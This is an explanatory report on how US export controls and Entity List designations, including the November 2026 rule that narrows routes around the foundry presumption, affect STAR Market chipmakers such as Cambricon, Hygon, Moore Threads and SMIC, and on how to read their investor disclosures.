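# US export controls and Entity List designations of chipmakers on Shanghai's STAR Market

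## How US export controls reach Chinese chipmakers

The STAR Market is the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. It opened in July 2019, admits companies that have yet to make a profit, and lets a share rise or fall by up to 20 per cent in a day, with no limit in the first five days of trading. Several of China's best-known chipmakers have raised money there, including Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads and SMIC. All four are subject to US export controls, the rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may go to which foreign buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules, which are set out in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

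Three of the four companies are fabless, meaning they own no chip factories and pay other companies to make the chips they design. Cambricon designs chips for artificial intelligence (AI), Hygon designs server processors and AI accelerators, and Moore Threads designs graphics processors. The fourth company, SMIC, is a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs.

A fabless designer needs design software and a foundry that is able and allowed to make its chips, so an export control can stop its best product almost overnight. A foundry needs machines, spare parts and engineers to maintain them. If it is cut off from new equipment, it can keep producing with what it has, but it struggles to expand or move to finer processes. The interests of the two can diverge, since a Chinese designer that loses its foundry in Taiwan may have to move its order to SMIC, a Chinese foundry.

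### Control by name and control by item

BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), the rule behind a large batch of chip-related designations, explains how the Entity List works. The list names organisations that the US government has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" are acting against US security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of doing so. A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, decides by majority vote which organisations to add. Removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can block either.

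Once BIS has designated a company, suppliers need a licence to send it items subject to the EAR. Each entry lists the items that need a licence (usually all of them) and the policy for reviewing applications. For most of the Chinese companies in the 2024 batch, the policy is a presumption of denial, under which BIS refuses a licence unless there is a strong reason to grant it. Some entries also carry a numbered footnote. Footnotes 4 and 5 matter most for chipmakers because they extend the licence requirement to many goods that foreign companies make outside the United States.

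Controls based on item or end use can prevent a company from buying what it wants even if it is not on the Entity List. BIS's Commerce Control List gives each type of sensitive item a code, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips. A seller needs a licence to send a chip covered by that code to China, whoever the buyer is. End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the goods, so even an ordinary item can need a licence if the seller knows it will help a Chinese factory make advanced chips.

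### One order, step by step

When a fabless company in Beijing sends its design for an AI chip to a foundry in Taiwan, US law applies at two points. It applies even if no American company is a party to the order and neither the design nor the chip passes through the United States.

US export controls apply first when the design files leave China. Designers of advanced chips depend heavily on American design software. In its October 2022 rule, BIS (2022) required a licence to send the technology for an advanced AI chip from China to anywhere in the world. The requirement applied if a company headquartered in China had developed the technology and it was the "direct product" of certain software subject to the EAR. BIS suggested that a foundry receiving such files consider confirming that the sender had obtained a licence. If the sender had none, a general prohibition in the EAR bars the foundry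 from doing anything further with the files.

The controls apply at a second point, when the finished chip leaves the foundry, through the foreign direct product rule. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) states that certain foreign-made items are subject to the EAR if their makers used US technology, software or tools. There are several such rules, and each combines a test of how the item was made with a test of what it is, where it is going or who will receive it. An advanced foundry will almost always meet the production test because it can hardly run a line without American equipment, so whether a rule applies usually depends on the chip and the customer.

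A foundry needs a licence to ship a chip to China if the chip counts as an advanced AI chip. If the chip is weaker but its designer has a footnote 4 designation, the foundry generally still needs a licence, because that footnote applies to the customer and covers chips of quite modest performance. Without that footnote, the foundry could ordinarily ship the weaker chip without a licence, at least until January 2025. The foundry, as exporter, must apply for any required licence and breaks US law if it ships without one, so a cautious foundry has good reason to turn away a doubtful order.

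### October 2022

BIS built most of this machinery on 7 October 2022. The rule created the 3A090 code for AI chips, added chipmaking equipment to the control list and brought in two new foreign direct product rules, one for advanced computing and one for supercomputers. It also set out which Chinese factories would count as advanced. According to the summary in BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the test covered factories making any of the following:

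- logic chips with non-planar transistors (transistors that rise from the surface of the silicon) at 16 or 14 nanometres or below;
- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash memory with 128 layers or more.

BIS applied a presumption of denial to license applications for Chinese-owned factories and would decide case by case on those for multinationals' factories in China.

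The rule also required US persons, including American citizens, permanent residents and companies, to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips at certain factories in China. BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it hard to know what a given chip was for, so it required the licence even when the person could not determine the end use. At a foundry, this requirement applies to the engineers who install and repair the machines. It took effect on 12 October, five days after the equipment controls and nine days before those on AI chips.

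The rule also extended the controls on 28 Chinese organisations that BIS had designated between 2015 and 2021, and added footnote 4 to their entries. They included four that BIS had linked in 2015 to supercomputers believed to be used in nuclear explosive work, five from June 2019 involved in the fastest class of supercomputers, and seven from April 2021 that it tied to China's military. Before October 2022, a foreign foundry could often make chips for a designated company without a US licence if the chips were not themselves subject to the EAR. Footnote 4 closed most of that gap for these 28, and BIS has since applied it to other organisations.

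### October 2023, and a worked example

The first version of the AI chip control covered a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, responded by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its leading products that exchanged data more slowly. The October 2023 rules dropped the condition on data-exchange speed.

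One of the two rules added to the manufacturing equipment under control. The other adjusted the chip parameters, kept the licence requirement for all of China, and extended it to further countries in the groups BIS labels D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The second rule took effect on 17 November 2023, according to ST&R's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023).

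When the US changed which countries the controls cover, it also added a test of where the parent company is based. An advanced AI chip needs a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore counts as Chinese for this purpose, even if its Singapore office is genuine.

The chip test now uses two measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, using the bit length that gives the highest result. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon with non-planar transistors. The rule put a data-centre chip in the top category, 3A090.a, if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its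 performance density at least 5.92. A lower category, 3A090.b, covers chips with a performance density below 5.92 if they have a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Cambricon's Siyuan 370, a 7-nanometre chip that the company launched in 2021, shows how this works. Cambricon gives its peak as 256 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers. So:

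TPP = 256 × 8 = 2,048

The chip's score of 2,048 is about 43 per cent of 4,800, so it does not reach the top category on raw performance. It does exceed 1,600, so its category depends on its density. The chip would need an area of less than about 346 square millimetres to reach a density of 5.92, or at most 640 to reach 3.2.

The Siyuan 370's area can only be estimated from Cambricon's figure of 39 billion transistors. Nvidia's A100, also a 7-nanometre chip, has 54.2 billion transistors in 826 square millimetres. With the same number of transistors per square millimetre, the Siyuan 370 would measure about 594 square millimetres and have a performance density of about 3.4, which would narrowly place it in the lower category of 3A090. If the chip were 8 per cent larger, it would fall outside 3A090 altogether. Any footnote 4 licence requirement on Cambricon's order would still apply, because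 it does not depend on TPP.

### December 2024

The next round, on 2 December 2024, mainly targeted China's ability to make its own advanced chips. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) reports new controls on 24 types of manufacturing equipment and three types of software tool.

Two other changes affect chip designers more directly. BIS put controls on certain high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. AI chips need this memory whether they are made in China or Taiwan, so a designer cannot avoid the control by moving production to China. BIS also specified that a software key, the code that unlocks a program or renews its licence, falls under the same control as the program itself, and the agency singled out keys for chip-design software in its explanation.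 If a designer already has such a program installed, renewing its licence may still require a US export licence.

The companion rule added 140 entries to the Entity List, with 136 in China, two in South Korea and one each in Japan and Singapore. Many are toolmakers or their subsidiaries, and some of these, such as Piotech, are listed on the STAR Market. BIS also changed 14 existing entries and introduced footnote 5, which it applied to nine of the new entries and seven existing ones, including SMIC.

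Footnote 5 does roughly the same for chip factories as footnote 4 does for chip designers. BIS applies it to organisations involved in making advanced chips, or at risk of becoming involved, and requires a licence to supply them with specified foreign-made chipmaking equipment that depends on US technology. The usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content may not apply. The rule has a sizeable exception for shipments from a group of allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which have two of the most important equipment industries. Those governments have their own controls. Toolmakers can no longer assume that equipment built elsewhere, such as in Singapore, is outside BIS's controls.

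### The foundry presumption

All the chip controls so far are difficult to apply because the foundry has to know what it is making, and much of that information comes from the customer. This problem led to a scandal in late 2024. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, but analysts took apart one of its AI processors and found silicon from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest foundry.

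In January 2025 BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which it said would help foundries and packaging companies comply with the EAR. Under the rule, anyone exporting a logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or below must presume that it belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres, unless they can show otherwise in one of several accepted ways. A designer's own calculation of total processing performance (TPP) is not enough, so a foundry would have to treat the Siyuan 370 as if it had passed the top threshold, even though its calculated TPP is 2,048.

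*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in South Korea's *Electronic Times*, sets out the three routes by paragraph. Under paragraph (a), the designer has approved or authorised status. Under (b), the foundry verifies the chip itself. Under (c), one of 24 BIS-approved packaging companies worldwide packages the chip and confirms that it has fewer transistors than a set limit, normally 30 billion. Smaller designers without approved status had been the main users of these exceptions. The Siyuan 370, with 39 billion transistors, would have exceeded the normal limit, but a typical phone or television chip could fall below it.

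In April 2026, BIS only postponed a 13 April deadline in the note that contains the presumption, and left the routes in place (BIS, 2026). Companies apply to BIS for approved status, and the same committee that controls the Entity List decides on their applications.

An interim final rule followed, in force since 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that its amendments "reduce the number of pathways to overcome the presumptions" for designers in places where AI chips need a licence. According to 이's report, the rule closes routes (b) and (c) to designers located in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country, designers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one, and designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

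| Route out of the presumption | What it requires | For a designer in China, or with a Chinese parent, since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Status of the designer | Approved or authorised status under the rule | Remains |
| (b) Check by the foundry | The foundry verifies the chip itself | Closed |
| (c) Approved packager | An approved company packages the chip and confirms the transistor count | Closed |

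BIS's general formula covers the same places as the list in 이's press report, because the places where AI chips need a licence are the three country groups and the five added countries. BIS's summary first refers to designers "located in" those places without mentioning their parents, but the next sentence gives the aim as oversight of companies *headquartered* in certain countries that use factories in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also describes the affected routes as depending on the location of the designer or the headquarters of its ultimate parent. The attribution of the closures to paragraphs (b) and (c) comes from 이's report. That report leaves unclear whether the parent test also applies to the five added countries, but this makes no difference to a Chinese company because China is in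 D:5.

A second press account, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026), reported on 22 November that TSMC had paused shipments to Chinese designers, putting chips for phones, televisions and cars at risk. The article attributes the pause to a new rule that stops foundries from relying on a customer's specifications to judge a chip's performance and treats 16- and 14-nanometre chips as suspect, but both features date from January 2025. The November change reduced the grounds on which a foundry could ship such chips. That is enough to explain a pause, because a foundry that had been shipping under (b) or (c) suddenly had no basis for doing so.

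Route (a) offers a Chinese designer less than the table suggests. The January 2025 terms reserved authorised status for companies from Taiwan and a set of friendly countries, and excluded those with a Chinese parent. A Chinese designer would therefore need approval, and the committee seems unlikely to approve a company it has put on the Entity List. The foundry can still apply for an ordinary licence. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain AI chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. For Cambricon or Moore Threads, though, the more obvious effect of that change is foreign competition in their home market.

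The November rule narrows the presumption and requires a licence for advanced chips going to the five added countries, with an exception for US-headquartered companies. It also requires a licence for chips going to data centres anywhere that give companies headquartered in China or other D:5 countries remote use of more than 12 million TPP of computing power.

Closing routes (b) and (c) changes little for a designer with a footnote 4 designation, because its foundry already needed a licence. The new burden falls mostly on Chinese designers that BIS has never designated and that had been legally buying ordinary 16-nanometre or finer chips in Taiwan. They can seek approval, go back to an older process that the presumption does not cover, or move the order to a foundry in China, where footnote 5 restricts the supply of new machines.

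## Finding which restrictions apply to each company

How much the November 2026 rule changes for a Chinese chip designer depends largely on whether BIS had already designated it. Public documents settle that question in four steps:

1. Take the company's full legal name from its stock exchange filings, in Chinese and English, with any former names and the names of its subsidiaries. Look for each one in the Entity List, which BIS publishes as a supplement to Part 744 of the EAR. Chinese names also appear there as aliases in Latin letters.
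2. Read the whole entry. It gives the licence requirement, any footnote, the policy for reviewing applications, and a reference to the notice in which BIS stated its reason. Check for later revisions too, because BIS can add a footnote years afterwards.
3. If no entry matches, find out whether designated organisations own half or more of the company.
4. Whatever the answer, check the controls on items and end uses, which apply without regard to the company's name.

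### Hygon and its three entries

Hygon, whose shares trade in Shanghai under the code 688041, appears as "Higon" in BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), in force since 24 June 2019. Searching the rule for "Hygon" leads to a subsidiary, a chip-design company in Chengdu, because the rule lists "Hygon" as an alias of that company.

| Entry | Some of its aliases | What the company is |
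|---|---|---|
| Higon | Higon Information Technology; THATIC; Haiguang Xinxi Jishu Youxian Gongsi | The company now STAR-listed as Hygon |
| Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit | Hygon | Designer of server chips, majority-owned by Higon |
| Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics Technology | HMC | Chip production company in which Higon has a substantial share |

The long alias in the first row confirms the match, because Hygon's current Chinese name differs from it only by the word *gufen*. This word marks a company limited by shares, the form a Chinese company takes before going public.

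The two Chengdu companies were joint ventures with AMD, an American processor maker. In 2016 AMD agreed to license them its technology for x86 processors, the design family that most of the world's servers use. AMD held 51 per cent of HMC and 30 per cent of the design company, so BIS designated a business that was majority-owned by an American company.

BIS based its decision more on Hygon's owner, the supercomputer maker Sugon, than on Hygon. It named Sugon as one of three organisations leading China's work on exascale machines, which perform at least a billion billion operations a second. Sugon had publicly acknowledged military users. BIS described Sugon as Higon's majority owner and concluded that Higon and the Chengdu companies posed a significant risk of acting against US interests. The notice cites no military sale by Hygon.

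Suppliers have since needed a licence for every item subject to the EAR. No licence exceptions apply, and applications face a presumption of denial. AMD stopped passing new technology to the ventures, and Hygon had to base later processors on the generation it already had.

The 2019 entries had no footnote when published, but in October 2022 BIS added footnote 4 to 28 existing entries, including five from June 2019 that it had tied to exascale supercomputers. The June 2019 notice added only Sugon, the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology and the three Hygon entries above, so all three Hygon entries carry footnote 4. Hygon went public in August 2022, three years after its designation but two months before BIS extended the controls to chips that foreign foundries make for it.

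### When ownership counts

At present, a subsidiary is not subject to Entity List restrictions just because its parent is listed. A supplier may deal with the subsidiary without an Entity List licence as long as the goods are not going on to the parent, but the ownership is a warning sign that the supplier has to look into.

In September 2025, BIS issued an affiliates rule that extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by designated organisations. The rule combined their holdings, so it covered a company in which one designated shareholder had 30 per cent and another had 25 per cent. BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025, about six weeks after it took effect, in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025).

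BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moves the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Unless BIS extends the suspension again or withdraws the rule, the restrictions on a designated company will then also apply to its majority-owned subsidiaries, even if BIS hasn't named them. Until then, it matters a good deal which subsidiaries BIS has named.

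The headquarters test in the AI chip controls is separate from the affiliates rule and still covers a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries while that rule is suspended.

### Cambricon and Moore Threads

Cambricon is easier to match. Its English legal name, Cambricon Technologies Corporation Limited, appears in BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (2022), in force since 16 December 2022. Nine other entries have Cambricon in their names, including companies in Shanghai, Nanjing, Xi'an and Hong Kong. All ten have a footnote 4 designation, and their license applications are reviewed under a presumption of denial.

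BIS gave the same reason for listing Cambricon and 11 other organisations, including an institute of the state defence electronics group CETC. It accused them of obtaining or trying to obtain American goods to help modernise China's armed forces, and said they were either government organisations that support the military or closely tied to such organisations. The notice does not separate the evidence on Cambricon from the evidence on the CETC institute, so an outsider cannot tell how strong the case against Cambricon alone was.

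Cambricon was designated after it listed on the STAR Market in July 2020, so its shareholders already owned the stock when they learned of the designation. Moore Threads' shareholders knew about its designation when they bought in, because BIS designated the company on 17 October 2023 and *流片不确定性升温，国产GPU四小龙股价集体重挫* (魏, 2026) gives 5 December 2025 as its first day on the STAR Market.

BIS (2023) added 13 entries to the Entity List in its notice on Moore Threads. Seven are under the name of Biren, another designer of graphics processors, whose shares trade in Hong Kong. Three are under Moore Threads' name, spelled "Moore Thread Intelligent Technology"; the spelling "Threads" appears only in an alias of the Beijing company. The other three have unrelated names, such as Light Cloud (Hangzhou) Technology, so a reader has to trace their ownership through other sources. All 13 have footnote 4 and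 a presumption of denial for licence applications. Goods in transit on 17 October had until 16 November to arrive, and all others needed a licence immediately.

The reason in this notice is the broadest of the group. BIS cited the companies' work on advanced computing chips, which can support AI for weapons and surveillance, and did not mention a military customer or an improper purchase. That reason would apply to any Chinese company that designs capable AI chips. Hygon could in principle argue that its ties to Sugon have loosened, but Moore Threads would have to give up its business to address the reason for its designation.

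Footnote 4 affects Cambricon and Moore Threads mostly in manufacturing, because it largely prevents foreign foundries from making even the two companies' weaker chips.

### SMIC, a former affiliate and the toolmakers

SMIC listed on the STAR Market in July 2020, and BIS designated it that December, citing China's policy of military-civil fusion and evidence of dealings between SMIC and the Chinese military industry. The licence review policy for SMIC was more lenient than the one for the designers. BIS set a presumption of denial for items needed only to make chips at 10 nanometres and below, and case-by-case review for everything else. American suppliers could therefore still apply for licences to equip SMIC's older production lines, with some prospect of approval.

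Later controls narrowed that opening. The US imposed limits on equipment and American engineers in October 2022, and BIS added footnote 5 to SMIC's entry in December 2024. In September 2025 BIS added two more Chinese companies, GMC Semiconductor Technology (Wuxi) and Jicun Semiconductor Technology, to the Entity List for acquiring US chipmaking equipment for SMIC.

The 2020 batch also included several SMIC affiliates, among them SJ Semiconductor, a chip-packaging company now listed on the STAR Market. SJ Semiconductor began as a joint venture of SMIC and the packaging company JCET. SMIC sold its stake in 2021, but the sale did not remove SJ Semiconductor from the Entity List, because removal requires a unanimous vote of the committee. SMIC's current list of subsidiaries therefore does not show every company that BIS designated along with it.

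Besides Piotech, the toolmakers in the December 2024 batch included ACM Research (Shanghai), a STAR-listed maker of wafer-cleaning equipment whose American parent is listed on Nasdaq. The Entity List restricts what a designated company can buy. Chinese foundries can still order these companies' machines, but the toolmakers may struggle to get foreign parts for them.

BIS has continued to add STAR-listed companies. In September 2025 it designated Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, which designs programmable chips and memory.

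### MetaX and Enflame

Two STAR-listed designers of AI chips, MetaX and Enflame, appear not to have been designated. Neither is named in the notices that designated Hygon, Cambricon and Moore Threads. Miao Tianyi, a partner at the investment firm Puzhuo Capital, also told the business magazine *Caijing* (财经杂志) that the Entity List had not previously restricted Enflame or its Hong Kong-listed rival Iluvatar (*最高跌超85%，国产GPU为何集体下跌？*, 2026).

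The evidence on MetaX is weaker. Miao did not list it among the companies he said had long been designated, but he did not explicitly say it was undesignated. BIS can add a name at any time, so anyone about to ship goods to either company should check the list that day.

| Company | Designated | Footnote | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon | June 2019 | 4, since October 2022 | Lost new AMD technology, then ordinary access to foreign foundries |
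| SMIC | December 2020 | 5, since December 2024 | Hard to buy equipment for advanced production |
| Cambricon | December 2022 | 4 | Lost ordinary access to foreign foundries |
| Moore Threads | October 2023 | 4 | Lost ordinary access to foreign foundries |
| MetaX | No designation found | – | AI chip controls and the foundry presumption |
| Enflame | Reported as not designated | – | AI chip controls and the foundry presumption |

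A chip designer that is not on the Entity List still faces the controls on advanced AI chips and high-bandwidth memory, and perhaps those on design software. Until November 2026, it could have a less powerful chip made abroad without a licence.

### What each company had left to lose

经济观察报's *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026) points out that the affected 16- and 14-nanometre processes have been in commercial use for more than a decade and are common in phones, cars and optical communications.

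According to the same report, a designer can still ask BIS to classify a chip in advance, even with routes (b) and (c) closed. If BIS finds that the chip is not controlled, the foundry can make it as before. 魏 mentions only the approval of designers as a remaining route. The two accounts are compatible if a classification counts as a BIS ruling that the presumption was wrong for that chip, rather than as something the foundry can establish itself. Either way, the designer has to wait for the US government before it can place the order.

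Foundries reacted within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC paused some orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtained US licences, and predicts that Chinese designers will be left mostly with 28- and 40-nanometre processes. 财新网's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026) reports that several Chinese AI chip companies had still been using Samsung and TSMC, and that Samsung had told some customers it would pause certain deliveries while it applied for licences. Two days later, 魏 wrote that talk of Samsung investigating who was behind its Chinese orders remained unconfirmed.

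Footnote 4 companies had little foreign chip production left to lose. In a comparison in 财经杂志, Miao writes that Cambricon, Moore Threads and Biren now have their main products made largely on Chinese production lines. He considers Enflame and Iluvatar, which are undesignated, the most exposed because they had kept TSMC and other foreign foundries as possible manufacturers of their next high-end chips. MetaX is also undesignated, but he thinks it depends less on foreign production because it settled early on a Chinese 12-nanometre line. He does not discuss Hygon, whose footnote 4 entries put it in the same legal position as Cambricon.

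Miao's account of Enflame needs some care because he is an investor describing other companies' supply chains. The closed routes had a transistor limit, normally 30 billion, which a large AI processor can easily exceed. A chip over the limit would have needed a licence or BIS's approval since January 2025, regardless of what happened in November 2026. The new rule therefore has the greatest effect on Enflame if its next chips are small enough to have used those routes. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reports that Enflame announced on 20 November that it was developing cloud AI chips with a domestic supply chain. That is compatible with Miao's view, since he described the foreign foundries as a reserve and expected no immediate effect on the delivery of existing orders.

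Moving production to China is harder for some designers than for others. An unnamed fund manager told 财经杂志 that Chinese foundries, short of advanced capacity, had given priority to the leading designers, and that some smaller designers had gone abroad as a result. Those smaller companies now have to come back and wait for capacity. Miao thinks Chinese foundries can take some of the work, with stable production at 14 nanometres and processes roughly equivalent to 7, but at lower yields and a much higher cost per chip than TSMC or Samsung.

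The rule could also affect Cambricon and Moore Threads indirectly, because returning orders compete for the production lines they already use. If the fund manager is right about priorities, the larger designers would be affected last. A brokerage analyst in the same article thought the market had overreacted and was pricing in the worst case.

### Other US lists

News reports sometimes confuse the Entity List with two other American lists, and SMIC is on all three. One of these is the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Since June 2026 the Defense Department has been barred from contracting with companies on that list. Being on it does not by itself create an export licence requirement, although it can damage a company's reputation and make suppliers wary.

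Enflame's case shows how the Pentagon's list can be confused with the Entity List. In January 2025 the Pentagon added the internet company Tencent, which was Enflame's largest shareholder before the flotation, to its list. This does not bring Enflame under the Entity List. The suspended affiliates rule would not change that if it were in force, because it does not count owners that are only on the Pentagon's list. Tencent's stake was also well below the 50% the rule requires.

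The third list comes from the Treasury. Under a presidential order of November 2020, amended in June 2021, Americans may not buy or sell the publicly traded securities of companies on the list, including SMIC's shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. The ban keeps most American money out of SMIC's shares but does not affect which machines SMIC can import. An Entity List designation does not by itself stop Americans from buying a company's shares.

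## Reading what the companies told investors

Investors considering shares in a designated chipmaker rely largely on the company's own account of the damage. BIS publishes its reason for a designation and its licensing policy, but not which suppliers have applied for licences or what it decided.

### Where to look, and in what order

The risk section of the prospectus is the best place to start. A STAR-listed company writes a prospectus when it goes public and usually another when it sells new shares, and its directors are legally responsible for the contents. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of, so the useful passages are the specific ones, such as a supplier's name, a percentage, or an admission that no substitute exists.

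The Shanghai Stock Exchange's written questions and the company's replies come next. Before a share sale can go ahead, the exchange sends the company one or more letters of questions, and the company answers publicly together with its sponsor, the investment bank that vouches for the application. Reviewers can press for figures that a prospectus leaves out. Cambricon's replies also put every change to the prospectus in bold, so it is easy to see what the company has reworded.

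The notice a company issues after its designation is usually short, and management often writes it before knowing how suppliers will react. The annual and quarterly reports are best read last, because their figures let a reader check everything else. All these documents are on the exchange's website or on Cninfo, a disclosure platform for Chinese listed companies.

The STAR Market's listing rules require a company to disclose any event likely to have a considerable effect on its share price, normally within two trading days. Such events include serious adverse changes in trade conditions and at important suppliers or customers, so a designation will usually qualify. The company judges how large the effect is. Companies must publish annual reports within four months of the end of the period, half-year reports within two months, and first- and third-quarter reports within one month.

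A company may withhold some names. Under a regulation in force since July 2025, the China Securities Regulatory Commission lets companies withhold trade secrets, including business information about a supplier or customer, if disclosure could seriously harm the company or someone else. In a regular report, the company can use a code name, give only a total or omit the detail. It must disclose the information once the reason for secrecy has gone, or if the information leaks or rumours spread. Annual reports still give the five largest suppliers' combined share of purchases.

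### Cambricon before and after its designation

BIS announced Cambricon's designation on 15 December 2022, during one of these reviews. The company had applied to sell new shares to at most 35 investors, and the exchange had sent it questions on 22 September and 24 November. Cambricon wrote about its supplies in four filings between 6 December and 7 February.

In its second-round reply of 6 December 2022, the company explained why its inventory had grown even though customers had placed few advance orders. It blamed the global chip shortage, which had lengthened the wait for some parts from 8–16 weeks to more than 50, and did not cite export controls.

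Cambricon (寒武纪 2022) gave a much fuller warning four days later in its draft placement prospectus. It bought wafers, the silicon discs on which foundries make chips, mainly from TSMC. Its design software and ready-made circuit designs came mainly from Cadence, Synopsys and Arm, and ASE and Amkor did most of the packaging and testing. The company wrote that some suppliers' products were scarce or exclusive and that it could not replace those suppliers quickly at low cost. It warned that worsening friction between China and the United States could considerably harm its supply, new products and moves to newer manufacturing processes.

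Cambricon repeated that warning on 16 December in a revised version of its first-round reply and gave more detail on its advanced-process project, a plan to design a 5-nanometre AI chip for data centres. It said TSMC's supply plans had met its needs so far and that it intended to use TSMC for the new chip too. In its view, only Samsung and Intel had comparable technology. Cambricon described the supply risk for the equipment, circuit designs and software it had to import as "none at present".

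Cambricon budgeted 949.7 million yuan for the project, including 222.5 million for the kinds of equipment it said it had to import. It allowed another 150 million for circuit designs and software, which it bought mainly from foreign companies.

Cambricon's answer on supply does not mention the Entity List, although it was published the day the designation took effect. The company may well have finished the text before BIS announced the designation. A filing's date shows when investors received a reassurance, but the facts behind it may be older.

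Cambricon had rewritten the risk factor by 7 February 2023, when it replied to the exchange's final letter. In the new version, the company reported the designation and said the effect on research and development was limited so far. It expected no major harm to product development or competitiveness because its core technology was its own. It also said that switching suppliers would add costs in the long run and might hurt results.

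| | Prospectus, 10 December | Revised reply, 16 December | Final reply, 7 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing suppliers | Not possible quickly at low cost | Same warning; changing foundry takes time and money | Will carry some cost in the long run |
| Advanced-process project | To receive 810 million yuan from the placement | To receive 718 million yuan; TSMC to make the chip | Not named |
| Entity List | Not yet designated | Absent from the answer on supply | Effect on research limited so far |

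The warning became milder after the event it had warned about. Cambricon dropped "hard to replace" from the heading and removed the passage on scarce and exclusive products. It also removed the sentence about harm to new products and newer processes. It kept the suppliers' names and still described its relations with them as stable. It did not say whether TSMC could keep making its chips, the main question raised in footnote 4.

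Perhaps Cambricon had learned by February that it could get more than it had feared, but it gave no figures to support that. Owning the technology protects a company's designs but does not secure a factory to make them. The limited effect on research is also weak evidence, because in December the company had done only preliminary work on the advanced-process project, and a design team can work for a long time before it needs a foundry.

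The sponsor, CITIC Securities, vouched for both replies as a whole. But the checks it listed for the December statements on supply were an interview with Cambricon's head of purchasing and a reading of company documents. In February it listed interviews with Cambricon's board secretary and its business and technical managers. Neither list includes a conversation with TSMC or any other supplier.

Cambricon's board also cut the planned placement on 15 December, from at most 2.472 billion yuan to 1.672 billion. The company had already lowered the ceiling once, from 2.65 billion. The board took 709 million yuan of the new cut from a project to design less advanced chips on established processes, and 92 million from the advanced-process project. In the board's resolution, the company attributed the change to the authorities' opinions in the review and to its own circumstances. It did not mention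 the Entity List, and the shared date is not evidence that the listing was a reason.

### How other companies described the damage

SMIC's notice of December 2020 was only a few sentences long, but it was more informative than Cambricon's February reply. SMIC said that designation would have no major adverse effect on its operations and finances in the short term, but would have one on research and new capacity at 10 nanometres and below. BIS had used the same threshold in its licence policy, so readers could match the company's statement with the rule.

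The two halves of SMIC's statement also deserve different weight. "No short-term effect" is likely to be true of almost any newly designated chipmaker, because a foundry can keep running the machines it has and a fabless company can sell the chips it has in stock. The company's expectations for its next process or product are more useful.

Hygon published its 2022 prospectus three years after its designation, so investors could compare the risk factor with accounts that mostly covered the period after the designation. But the prospectus predated footnote 4, so a shareholder who kept relying on it would have missed the restriction on foreign foundries.

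In its 2025 prospectus, Moore Threads said that designation had forced it to find new suppliers. Cambricon, by contrast, had described switching suppliers as a future cost. A useful next check is how much the new suppliers can make, and at what cost.

Enflame's statement of 20 November 2026 about developing cloud AI chips with a domestic supply chain concerns future products. It could be true even if a foreign foundry still makes some of its current chips. To judge the risk, an investor would need to know which process the new chips use, when volume production starts and how much capacity Enflame has secured.

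### Testing a reassurance against the accounts

Five items in a company's reports can help test its claim that operations are normal. Inventory often rises when a company stocks up before a restriction and falls when it can't replace what it sells. Prepayments can jump if a new foundry requires advance payment for scarce capacity. A change in the share of purchases from the five largest suppliers may mean that one of them has left. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods, tends to fall if the new foundry charges more or produces more faulty chips. Delays to new products may mean that engineers are adapting a design to another manufacturing process.

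Each of these changes can also have an ordinary cause. Cambricon's inventory is a good example, because the exchange made the company break it down just before the company was added to the Entity List.

| Cambricon's inventory | End of 2019 | End of 2020 | End of 2021 | September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value before write-downs, million yuan | 53.4 | 98.8 | 316.9 | 492.5 |
| Share more than a year old | 1.7% | 11.9% | 10.6% | 15.1% |
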